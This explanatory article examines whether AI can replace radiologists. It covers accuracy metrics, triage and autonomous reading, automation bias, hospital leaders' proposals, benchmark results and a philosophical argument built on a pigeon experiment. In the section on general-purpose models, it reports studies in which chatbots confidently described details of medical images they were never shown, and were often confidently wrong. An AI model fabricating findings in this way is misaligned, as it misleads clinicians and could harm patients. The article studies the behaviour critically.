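# Radiologists and AI: replacement, automation bias and the division of labour

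## What does a radiologist do, and where can AI enter the work?

Radiologists are physicians who interpret images of the inside of the body for other doctors and sometimes use them to guide a needle or a catheter. The images come from X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray views) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Since the early 2000s, companies have sold software that helps interpret these images. Current versions use neural networks, which are programs that learn from large numbers of example images, and they match or beat trained radiologists on some reading tasks. According to Knowable Magazine, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years, but the profession has kept growing.

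Radiology has attracted more of this software than any other specialty. Golshani and Joseph reviewed 1,430 authorisations of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed up to the end of 2025, and found that 1,094 had come through the agency's radiology panel. *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from Golshani's company, GigHz, reports the count. Golshani, a radiologist, attributes radiology's share to the digital images, common file standards and systems for carrying scans to the person reading them that the specialty already had. An authorisation is permission to sell, so the count doesn't show how many hospitals use the devices.

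### One scan, from request to report

Suppose a family doctor orders a chest CT scan for a 64-year-old woman with a persistent cough. A radiologist chooses the protocol that will best answer the doctor's question: which part of the body to cover, whether to inject contrast dye, and how fine the slices should be. Sometimes another kind of scan, or none, would be better. A technologist then runs the scanner. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes how the images go to the department's digital archive, which puts them on the worklist of a radiologist with the right specialisation.

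The radiologist then goes through the slices and finds a 9-millimetre nodule in the right lung. By itself, the nodule means little. If a scan from three years ago shows it at the same size, it is probably harmless. If the old scan shows no nodule, the new one may be cancer, and a history of melanoma would change the odds again. Haygood, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology*, observed five radiologists at a Texas cancer centre as they wrote 62 reports. For each report, the radiologists consulted an average of 3.2 earlier scans and 4.6 documents, such as pathology results and clinical notes. The numbers would probably be lower in an emergency department, because patients at the cancer centre come back for years. The radiologists cited only 3 of the 285 documents they opened, so much of the context they consulted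 does not appear in the finished reports.

The report goes to the family doctor, usually with advice on what to do next. If the nodule is new, the radiologist also makes a phone call and discusses the case at a tumour board (the meeting at which surgeons, oncologists and radiologists decide a patient's treatment). There may also be a biopsy, in which a radiologist uses CT to guide the needle. The search through the slices is the only part of this work that is image reading in the narrow sense.

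The share of the working day that radiologists spend reading images varies between hospitals and between studies. Observers followed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals for about 154 hours in 2012 and found that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*. In the same study, preparing and monitoring scans took another 12.7% and image-guided procedures 10.9%, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. *Qualitative and Quantitative Workplace Analysis of Staff Requirement* (Streit, Uhlig and colleagues, 2021) found that senior radiologists in the MRI unit of a German university hospital spent 40% of their time on images and 47% on other work. The unit's residents, who are doctors in training, together spent 188 minutes a day on case conferences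 and tumour boards, 102 on preparing patients and 70 on scan protocols. At a children's hospital in Ohio, radiologists spent 52% of their time on interpretation, Radiology Business reports.

Some estimates of the share of time radiologists spend reading images are higher. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz arrives at 66.7%, but he counts performing an examination together with interpreting it. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), a co-founder of Rad AI, which sells reporting software, claims 75 to 80% for reporting alone. The measured figures come from small studies that lean towards teaching hospitals, and radiologists in private practice may well spend more of their time reading, so Langlotz reran his calculation at 80%. Even a system that read every image perfectly would leave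 between a fifth and well over half of the working day unchanged.

Some of that other work interrupts the reading. In one study of on-call radiologists, phone calls came as often as every four minutes, according to *The Radiology Virtual Reading Room*, and a radiologist on call can expect two or three interruptions while reading a routine CT of the abdomen and pelvis. Many of these calls are from colleagues asking for advice, which is part of the service radiologists provide.

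### Scoring a reader

Researchers need a score to compare a radiologist with a machine, and the wrong score can make a useless reader look excellent. In an invented example, 1,000 women without symptoms have a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and five of them have cancer. That proportion is realistic, since PRAIM, a large German study, found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened without AI, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A reader calls 54 of the 1,000 mammograms suspicious.

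| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader calls positive | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Reader calls negative | 1 | 945 | 946 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a reader correctly calls positive, which in the table is 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom a reader correctly calls negative, here 945 of 995, or 95%. Predictive value is the share of a reader's positive or negative calls that are correct. Of the 54 women called positive, only 4 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is 7.4%. Of the 946 called negative, 945 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 99.9%. The positive predictive value is low because the disease is rare, not because the reader is careless. With so many healthy people, even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false positives than true ones.

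A rule that called every mammogram normal would be right about 995 of the 1,000 women, or 99.5%, against 94.9% for the reader in the table, but it would find no cancers. Its negative predictive value, the share of cleared mammograms that are truly normal, would also be 99.5%. If a company advertises a figure of 99.9% for its software, that is an improvement of four women in a thousand over a rule that ignores the image. A more useful figure is how many of the five cancers the software cleared.

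Most readers grade their suspicion on a scale, and someone has to choose the cut-off for a positive call. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the grades rank women with cancer above women without it, whatever the cut-off. Pairing each of the 5 women with cancer with each of the 995 without gives 4,975 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the woman with cancer has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting half. If four of the women with cancer each outrank 970 women without it and the fifth outranks only 597, the woman with cancer ranks higher in 4,477 pairs, and the AUC is 0.90. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The rule that calls everyone normal gives everyone the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

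Even with a high AUC, a reader must still choose a cut-off that trades missed cancers against false positives. To catch the fifth cancer in this example, the reader would also have to call positive the 398 healthy women who rank above the woman who has it, and specificity would drop to 60%. Real cut-offs can be even more lenient. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, summarises a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI scans. Without AI, they had an AUC of 0.882 and, at the chosen cut-off, a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 46.7%. With AI, the AUC was 0.916, sensitivity was 96.8% and specificity was 50.1%.

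These calculations require knowing which five women have cancer. Researchers score the readings against a reference standard, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or the verdict of an expert panel. In screening, women with a normal result do not usually get a biopsy, so the missed cancer in the table stays hidden until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. A cancer diagnosed after a normal result and before the next scheduled screening is called an interval cancer. If researchers stopped follow-up too early, they would count the woman with the missed cancer as a correct negative and calculate the reader's sensitivity as 100%.

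### Where the software enters

AI can help before there is an image to read. Langlotz cites work in which software could have chosen the protocol for 69% of examinations with 95% accuracy, and several groups are building tools that summarise a patient's records. But the dispute over replacement is mostly about software that analyses the image. There, it matters a great deal whether the radiologist or the software reads the image first, and which one's decision is final.

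The mildest use of AI is to sort the queue. The software processes each new scan before a radiologist opens it and moves likely emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, up the list. FDA's *Product Classification* limits this type of product to prioritising and notifying, with no other output from its analysis. A radiologist still reads every scan and decides. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that in one clinical deployment the average wait for a report on CT scans showing a blood clot in the lung fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. A simulation with chest X-rays suggests that the longest waits can grow, presumably because an emergency that the software misses moves down the list. Kettering General Hospital in England uses AI this way to look for lung cancer, and NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early* describes patients who could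 have an X-ray and the follow-up CT in one visit.

Other software marks findings while the radiologist reads. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) says such software is meant to "direct the clinician’s attention" to parts of an image that may show abnormalities. Older products only drew a mark. According to Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for mammography, most newer ones for breast imaging also give a level of suspicion. The radiologist sees the image and the marks together on the screen, and decides. Checking whether each mark shows a real abnormality takes time. In a study of 18,680 chest X-rays that the 2026 review cites, reading took 13.3 seconds on average with AI and 14.8 without, and the saving came from images on which the software had found nothing.

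When AI gives a second opinion afterwards, the radiologist first reads the image unaided and records a result. The software then raises an alert if its reading disagrees. Vara's product does this when a radiologist has graded a mammogram as harmless and the software rates it as very suspicious, according to the company's entry in Grand Challenge, a register of AI products. The radiologist then looks again, or an arbitrator (a further reader who settles disagreements) takes the case, so a human decides either way. This order prevents the software from influencing the first reading, but it can't save any reading time.

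In report drafting, the software first writes a preliminary text from the image, and the radiologist then checks it against the scan, edits it and signs. Aidoc (2026), announcing FDA support for its chest X-ray tool First Read, promises that the clinician keeps final approval. First Read was still investigational in December 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Imaging Technology News describes a more limited drafting tool that hospitals can already buy. With this tool, the radiologist reads the scan and dictates first, and the software turns the dictation into the summary at the end of the report.

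European breast screening gives AI more opportunity because it uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and an arbitrator can settle disagreements. AI can replace one of the two radiologists. The other radiologist and the software then read each mammogram independently, and no other human needs to look at it if they agree. Vara holds a CE mark for this use, which certifies that it meets European safety standards. In a study described in the 2026 review, Ng and colleagues simulated a cautious version of this approach on more than 280,000 mammograms. The AI's reading counted only if it matched the first radiologist's, and a second radiologist read every other case. In the simulation, this cut second human readings by up to 87%.

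In autonomous reading, a hospital or screening programme acts on an AI system's reading of an image without a radiologist looking at it. The EU has allowed this since 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it finds no abnormalities and sends the rest to a radiologist, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. In September 2026 Vara obtained the first CE mark for software that divides breast screening in a similar way. The software alone reports the mammograms it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, but it does not expect programmes to adopt the system immediately. The software's decision is final for the cases it clears, although people choose the cut-off and monitor the system.

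Evidence for one of these uses does not carry over to another. The Next Web points out that PRAIM, the study Vara presents as the basis for its certificate, tested radiologists reading with AI support, not autonomous reading.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

In most of these arrangements, a person who has seen the image also learns the software's result and has to weigh it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might notice a thin bright crescent along the inside of the skull but sign the scan off as normal because the software flagged no bleeding. Aidoc itself lists automation bias among the known risks of report drafting.

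Automation neglect means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, a radiologist who has seen a program mistake a shirt button for a lung nodule might ignore its next twenty marks, even though nineteen of them are right. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, says in Knowable Magazine that AI makes mistakes that look silly to a human, and that one of them is enough for a radiologist to dismiss the system.

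Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Kottler suggests monitoring how often radiologists agree with the software. A radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a system that is 95% accurate must have accepted at least four wrong ones. The check is crude, because a radiologist who accepts exactly 95 may have accepted all five errors and rejected five correct results. To know whether radiologists are accepting the right results, a department needs the patients' outcomes.

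Complementarity means that a human and an AI system perform better together than either does alone. Langlotz illustrates it in Knowable Magazine with a hypothetical program that detects 95% of lung nodules where radiologists detect 90%. Out of 100 nodules, the program misses five. If the radiologist would have spotted three of those, the pair can find 98. If the radiologist would also have missed all five, the pair can find only 95, the same as the program alone. The 98 is a maximum, reached only if the radiologist never dismisses a nodule that the program correctly marked. It also doesn't account for false alarms, which add up across the two readers.

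## What is the case for replacing radiologists?

The case for replacing radiologists builds on the possibility that a radiologist would miss the same findings as the program and so add nothing to it. In its strongest form, the argument concerns one kind of image at a time and compares software with the radiologists that hospitals actually have:

1. On some kinds of image, such as screening mammograms, software is at least as accurate as radiologists.
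2. Software does not tire, so it reads as well at the end of a night shift as at the start.
3. Once a hospital has the software, reading one more scan costs very little.
4. Hospitals have too few radiologists, so patients wait for results.
5. Most screening images are normal, so radiologists spend much of their reading time on healthy people.

The conclusion is that software should read these images first and radiologists should see only the ones it marks as abnormal. The software would have to be accurate on its own, because no radiologist would look at the images it cleared, but it wouldn't have to do everything a radiologist does. Whether accuracy would be enough to justify trusting it is a separate dispute.

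### Hinton's forecast and Katz's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton made a much broader claim in 2016, when he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" (quoted in Eadicicco, *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't*, CNN, February 2026). He expected deep learning, the technique behind today's neural networks, to do the job better within five to ten years. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly.

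Mitchell Katz's proposal is closer to the argument above. Katz, a doctor of internal medicine, has run NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, since 2018. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel on 25 March 2026, provided hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he wanted AI to read breast screening images first and radiologists to check the abnormal results. He expected "major savings" and better access to screening. He said regulation stood in the way, and asked the other hospital leaders why they shouldn't press New York State to let AI read images "without a radiologist". Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital system with tight finances, called the idea a "game-changer".

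Radiologists replied angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. But radiologists also make mistakes, at an average rate of 3 to 5% in diagnostic imaging, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. Some patients would be harmed either way, so Suhail would need to show that AI-only reading would harm more of them.

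Seth's more careful reply, in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk -- it moves it to patients*, is that finding an abnormality is different from deciding what it means for a patient with a particular history, and that without a radiologist it is unclear who answers for a mistake. Seth is a radiologist at Rad AI, which sells reporting software to radiologists, so his employer benefits if they keep their jobs. Still, he thinks it "highly likely" that autonomous reading will become viable. He and Katz disagree largely about whether it already is.

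### What "3 times out of 10,000" measures

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the panel that his system's AI was "actually better than human beings". (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes a similar remark to Katz.) For women not at high risk, Lubarsky said, a negative result misses a cancer only about 3 times in 10,000.

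Lubarsky is the only traceable source for the figure. Neither Radiology Business nor the nursing site's *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* cites a study, gives the length of follow-up, or specifies whether a radiologist also read the women's mammograms. If the figure comes from Westchester's own patients, a radiologist presumably did, since Katz was asking for a rule change to allow mammograms to be read without one.

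As Lubarsky worded it, the figure is the share of negative results that are wrong, so the negative predictive value is 99.97%. In a group of 10,000 women with 50 cancers, software that cleared 9,000 women at this error rate would miss about 3 of the 50. But his claim excluded high-risk women, and cancer is rarer among the rest. If they had 20 cancers per 10,000, software that again cleared 9,000 at the same error rate would miss about one cancer in seven. The figure also doesn't count false alarms, and software can keep its wrong negatives very low by flagging many healthy women as suspicious.

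Radiologists do about as well on this measure. Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a commercial AI system on more than 30,000 screening examinations from 2010 to 2019. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that the system's negative predictive value was comparable to the radiologists', but it produced more false positives, especially among the examinations it rated as intermediate risk. The researchers warn in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that recalls would rise markedly if radiologists called back every woman in that group. Under Katz's plan, a radiologist would look at those mammograms first and could dismiss many of them, but this would take up some of the time the plan is meant to save.

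*AI Model Reduces False Positives in Screening Mammograms*, a study by Pedemonte and colleagues, comes closer to testing what Katz proposed. Their software picked out mammograms that were not suspicious, so that radiologists would read only the others. The study reports that in a US dataset of 11,592 mammograms, this would have cut radiologists' reading by 41.6% with minimal change in the number of cancers found. The researchers had set the acceptable loss at 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or about 3 of the 101 cancers in that dataset. Pedemonte works for Whiterabbit.ai, an AI company, and the result comes from datasets, not from a clinic that had stopped reading the cleared images. The result also suggests that the savings are limited, because software held to this standard cleared fewer than half of the mammograms even though nearly all screening mammograms are normal.

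### How accurate is specialised software?

The claim that AI is as accurate as radiologists has its best support in breast screening, but much of the evidence measures something narrower. In an analysis that DOTmed describes, AI found nearly 90% of 500 breast cancers. Radiologists had already detected all 500, so they would score 100% on this set, and the result can't show how many cancers only the AI would find. The study did include at least one such cancer elsewhere. A 54-year-old woman found a lump 11 months after a normal screening result, and when the AI was run on the old mammogram, it marked the place where the cancer had grown. The software was less accurate on invasive lobular cancers and on grade I cancers, which look the least aggressive. Radiologists still read mammograms in randomised trials such as Sweden's MASAI, so those trials don't test AI alone.

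Some newer specialised systems draft whole reports. In June 2026 Harrison.ai released Harrison.Rad 1.5, trained on about 6 million imaging studies. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model That Can Draft Reports* (2026) reports that it had a median score of 86.5 on the short-case part of the exam that British radiologists sit, where the average pass mark was 73.2. Every other model the company tested failed. On an older part of the exam, which tests rapid reading, a version of the system passed only 24.3% of the exam sheets.

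Harrison.ai ran these tests itself and has not released the exam questions. In *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, it calls the result a useful stress test and invites outside researchers to check it. The page also cites an independent 2026 study in which radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham judged reports by four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays. They accepted up to 75.5% of the reports by the previous Harrison model and 16 to 57% of the others'. The company's chief executive describes the product as a draft for a radiologist to review and sign, and doesn't argue for replacement.

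A model that scores well at one hospital can be less accurate on images from others, by as much as 20 percentage points according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Among models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at a single hospital. Katz would therefore need to see a product's results at his own 11 hospitals.

### How accurate are general-purpose models?

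Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini also read medical images, though their makers did not build them for radiology. The longest-running comparison with radiologists comes from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four radiologists, four trainees and five models on 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases. Each had to name the single most specific diagnosis, with half a point for a partly correct answer. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test two months later with a new Google model. A second edition with 200 cases and 16 models followed in July 2026, with results reported in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

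| Date | Cases | Radiologists | Trainees | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 50 | 83% | 45% | GPT-5, 30% |
| November 2025 | The same 50 | 83% | 45% | Gemini 3.0 Pro, 51% (57% in a slower reasoning mode) |
| July 2026 | 200 | 988.7 of 2,000 points | Not given | Claude Fable 5, 758 points |

The 2026 points depend on readers' stated confidence as well as their accuracy, so they are not percentages of correct answers. A confident wrong answer lost as many points as a confident right answer earned, and "I don't know" scored zero. At 10 points per case, a model that was always fully confident and got 110 of the 200 cases right would earn 1,100 points, lose 900 and finish with 200. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists, but many models were confidently wrong. This matters for Katz's plan because the software has to recognise which cases to pass to a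 radiologist.

To make the test hard, the researchers chose complex cases for the first edition. Each had one definite diagnosis, and none needed laboratory results. The scores are therefore a poor guide to performance in routine screening, where most patients are healthy. The best score on the same 50 cases rose from 30% to at least 51% in about two months, which shows how fast the models are improving. Any claim that general models are far behind radiologists should therefore include a date.

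AI models still seem to have difficulty comparing scans over time. In *MedBench v5*, a June 2026 test of medical models, the best general models averaged only around 50 points on tasks with images, including three-dimensional scans from several dates. These scores leave room for improvement, but the test didn't include radiologists, so it doesn't show how large the gap to a human reader is.

Some high scores may have little to do with the images. In *Mirage*, a paper from Stanford, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without providing the images. More than 60% of the time, on average, the models confidently described visual details of the missing images. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing chest X-rays, brain scans and other medical images, it named diseases far more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis.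 A patient could therefore get a diagnosis based on no image if an upload fails unnoticed.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard image tests, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy. Finally, the researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large set about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading AI models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This was possible only because many answers could be guessed from the wording of the questions and patterns in the set, so outscoring radiologists on such a test is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

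The nursing site presents this finding as evidence against Katz, but Asadi and colleagues tested general models that answer written questions. Mammography software that scores each image for suspicion gets no question from which to guess. The finding also does little to weaken Datta and colleagues' results, because every case came with the same written instruction and only the image could distinguish one case from another.

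### Fatigue, cost and the shortage

Software can give inconsistent answers even though it doesn't get tired. In the first edition of their test, Datta and colleagues ran each model three times on the same cases. Agreement between the runs was substantial for GPT-5, moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and poor for Claude Opus 4.1. Specialised image software is usually more repeatable, but it also repeats its mistakes. A radiologist told Works in Progress about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

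Software can be cheap to run. CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from 2017, is free and can classify a chest X-ray in under a second on one consumer graphics card, according to Works in Progress. American radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025. But a hospital's savings depend on how much of its budget goes to radiologists. Jack Brunner directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, which Katz used to run. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference in April 2026, he says radiologists' labour accounts for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion annual budget. The department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years, and Brunner concludes that replacing every radiologist would not close it. He is right, but 1% of the budget is $92 million a year, and a hospital leader could reasonably want to save part of that.

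False alarms would reduce the savings. An earlier generation of software marked suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists, and by 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms in the United States. Works in Progress describes a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. The seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. That software was much weaker than today's, and radiologists made the decisions, so we can't use the study to predict how AI would do alone. But it does show how a cheap reading can lead to expensive follow-up. Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News that current detection software can also slow radiologists down, because they have to sort the true findings from the false ones.

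The shortage of radiologists is perhaps the strongest part of the case. Britain has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, according to a Royal College of Radiologists figure in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. The same report cites a projection that imaging in the United States will grow by up to 25% over the coming decades. El Espectador reports that the number of radiologists is expected to grow by 26% or more over three decades. If both projections hold, supply will grow barely faster than demand, and today's vacancies will remain. A patient whose X-ray would otherwise wait for days could be better off having it read promptly by software that is slightly worse than a radiologist.

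But the hours AI frees up can't both ease the shortage and produce the promised savings. If AI cleared normal mammograms, a hospital could have its radiologists work through the backlog of other scans, which would help patients but wouldn't lower the wage bill. Or it could employ fewer radiologists and keep the backlog.

### From one kind of image to the whole job

People often conflate three claims in this debate: that AI reads one kind of image better than radiologists, that it could do a radiologist's whole job, and that the job will disappear. Each needs different evidence. In 2017, according to Works in Progress, CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia. That result did not show that it could choose a scan protocol, guide a biopsy needle or advise a surgeon. Although the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices for radiology, most radiology models detect a single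 finding in one type of image. About 60% of the models concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of US imaging.

Defenders of the profession also point to how radiologists spend their time. Works in Progress argues that radiologists freed from some reading would shift to other tasks, citing the Vancouver study, in which interpreting images took about 36% of the day. One reader of the article objected that the other 64% included meals, as well as teaching and image-guided procedures, which not all radiologists do. The objection is fair, and Langlotz's alternative assumption of 80% allows for it.

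Either way, the time-use argument proves less than its defenders want. Suppose AI took over 41.6% of all reading, the share Pedemonte and colleagues reported for mammograms. If reading takes 36.4% of the day, that would free about 15% of radiologists' time, and a department of 20 could do the same work with 17. If reading takes 80%, it would free a third, and 13 or 14 radiologists would be enough. These figures are probably too high, because normal mammograms are quick to read and other scans are harder to hand over. But they show that a hospital could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with software that can't do the whole job, even if the remaining work keeps the profession from disappearing.

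Whether radiology jobs disappear also depends on how many scans doctors order. Around 2000, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and Works in Progress cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Results came back sooner, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The same could happen with AI, but it is less likely in breast screening, the area Katz has picked, because the number of screening mammograms depends mainly on how many women are eligible and how often they come. Faster reading would not create much new demand there.

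Mehr News' *پیش بینی آینده رادیولوژیستها باوجود هوش مصنوعی* summarises three scenarios for 2035 by Jan Beger, Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten. In all three, AI reads more routine images by itself, humans keep clinical responsibility and radiologists spend more of their time on complex cases. The scenarios differ in the number of radiologists, their pay and their job security. In the optimistic one, demand for imaging grows faster than each radiologist's output, so hospitals don't need to cut staff.

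### What continued hiring shows

So far, hospitals have kept hiring. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and average pay was over 48% higher than in 2015, according to Works in Progress. Eadicicco cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The five years in Hinton's forecast ended in 2021 and the ten years end in 2026. The profession has grown since he spoke, so his forecast was wrong about the date. If medical schools had followed his advice, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse.

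Hiring is poor evidence against Katz, however. He said that AI could replace radiologists if regulators allowed it, and they mostly haven't. American hospitals still need a doctor to read and sign for nearly every scan, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Under those rules, a hospital would keep hiring radiologists whether AI was dangerous or read mammograms better than they did.

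The same caution would apply if radiologists began to lose their jobs. Suhail told Radiology Business that hospitals are happy to cut costs at patients' expense as long as it is legal. If he is right, a hospital might replace its radiologists with software that misses more cancers than they did, and the fall in employment would look like a success for AI. To judge Katz's proposal, researchers would have to follow patients whose images no radiologist saw and compare their missed cancers and false alarms with those of similar patients whose images a radiologist read.

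## Does high accuracy justify trusting an AI diagnosis?

Even if researchers followed those patients and found that the software missed no more cancers and raised no more false alarms than radiologists, some philosophers would not let it replace them. They think trust in a diagnosis requires more than a good record. Ramón Alvarado of the University of Oregon argues this by comparing diagnostic AI to pigeons that scientists had trained a few years earlier to recognise breast cancer.

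### The pigeon experiment

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) trained hungry pigeons to classify microscope images of breast tissue, with no instruction beyond feedback on their choices. Each bird worked in a box with a touchscreen. It pecked a white square to bring up an image, then pecked the image several times until a blue and a yellow button appeared beside it, one meaning benign and the other malignant. A correct choice released a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the bird got no food and saw the same image again until it chose correctly.

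The first four birds trained on 24 images, half of them malignant. Their accuracy rose from chance, 50%, to 85% after 15 days. A bird could do that by memorising the images, so the researchers then mixed in 24 new ones. Either answer earned food on the new images, so the birds couldn't learn from the test. They did almost as well on these as on the old ones, which means they had picked up something in the tissue that goes with cancer. They relied partly on colour. Four other birds that learned from images without the differences in colour and brightness got only about 70% of new images right.

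The birds did worse on mammograms. In one task, they had to spot microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. In the other, they had to tell whether the lump in each image was malignant or benign.

| Task | Familiar images, first test day | New images, first test day | Radiologists and residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides: benign or malignant | 87% | 85% | Not tested |
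| Mammograms: specks or no specks | 83% | 69% | 97% without specks, 70% with |
| Mammograms: benign or malignant lump | 71% | 50% | About 80% |

The comparison on specks favours the birds, because they saw small cropped regions while the radiologists had to search whole mammograms. With lumps, the birds needed almost 12 weeks of training. Two of them reached about 80% accuracy on the training images and two about 60%, but all four had memorised those images and could only guess on new ones.

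Levenson and colleagues also pooled the responses of four birds to 48 tissue slides, giving each slide a suspicion score from 0 to 4 for the number of birds that pecked the button for cancer. The pooled score had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for the individual birds. They call this 99% accuracy in their discussion, but an AUC measures how well a score ranks cancerous slides above benign ones, not the share of correct answers. The birds had already trained on all 48 slides, so the result is weak evidence of how a flock would do with new patients.

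Levenson told Yee (2015), in *Forget Watson -- it's the pigeons you should worry about*, that we know too little about human visual capability. His team thought pigeons could stand in for doctors in tests of image quality, though he wasn't proposing to use them for diagnosis. In one test, compressing the slides to 7% of their file size reduced the birds' accuracy from 94% to 79%, but it recovered to 92% after further training on the compressed images.

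### Alvarado's argument

Real pigeons are not good enough to read mammograms. They failed to detect cancerous masses on X-rays, although the University of Oregon's article about Alvarado's work, *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, opens by claiming that they quickly learn to do so. Alvarado's argument therefore has to rely on a hypothetical pigeon that reads new mammograms as accurately as the best software and costs only its feed.

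Most people would probably still hesitate to let pigeons clear their mother's mammogram. Some of that hesitation may be prejudice. During the Second World War, the psychologist B.F. Skinner proposed using pigeons to guide bombs by pecking at a target on a screen. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Can pigeons replace radiologists* (2015), the project ended because nobody took pigeons seriously. The hesitation supports Alvarado only if there is a good reason for it that also applies to software.

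Alvarado (2022), in *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?*, begins with Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who want deep learning to replace radiologists say that it is more accurate, costs less and has more predictive power.
2. Suppose all of this were true of a pigeon.
3. We would still not have sufficient reason to trust the pigeon in the way Hinton and others would have us trust the software.
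4. If these advantages are not enough for the pigeon, they are not enough for the software.
5. So even if the software has them, they don't justify trusting it enough to replace radiologists.
6. In addition, nobody has established that deep neural networks are reliable, and there are fundamental obstacles to doing so.
7. Until someone does, we can't credit the software with the reliability that a medical device needs.
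8. So we have no good reason to advocate replacing radiologists with it.

Alvarado accepts the accuracy figures in steps 1 to 5 but argues that they are not enough, then questions in steps 6 and 7 whether we can know they are true. Better evidence of reliability would therefore answer steps 6 and 7 but not steps 1 to 5. Alvarado's conclusion could also be right even if replacing radiologists with AI would turn out well, because it doesn't predict harm.

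The University of Oregon article stresses that neither a computer nor a pigeon can explain how it reached an answer in the way a human can, so people can't question the result. It mentions a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. The program was accurate on the test photographs, but it would presumably have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, and counting its past errors would not have revealed this flaw.

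In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (2022), Alvarado argues that AI could earn at most epistemic trust, which means trust in something purely as a source of information, and he leaves open whether it deserves even that. Patients also trust doctors to care for them, and Alvarado thinks extending that trust to software would be a confusion. On this view, software could at best take over the part of a radiologist's job that involves supplying information.

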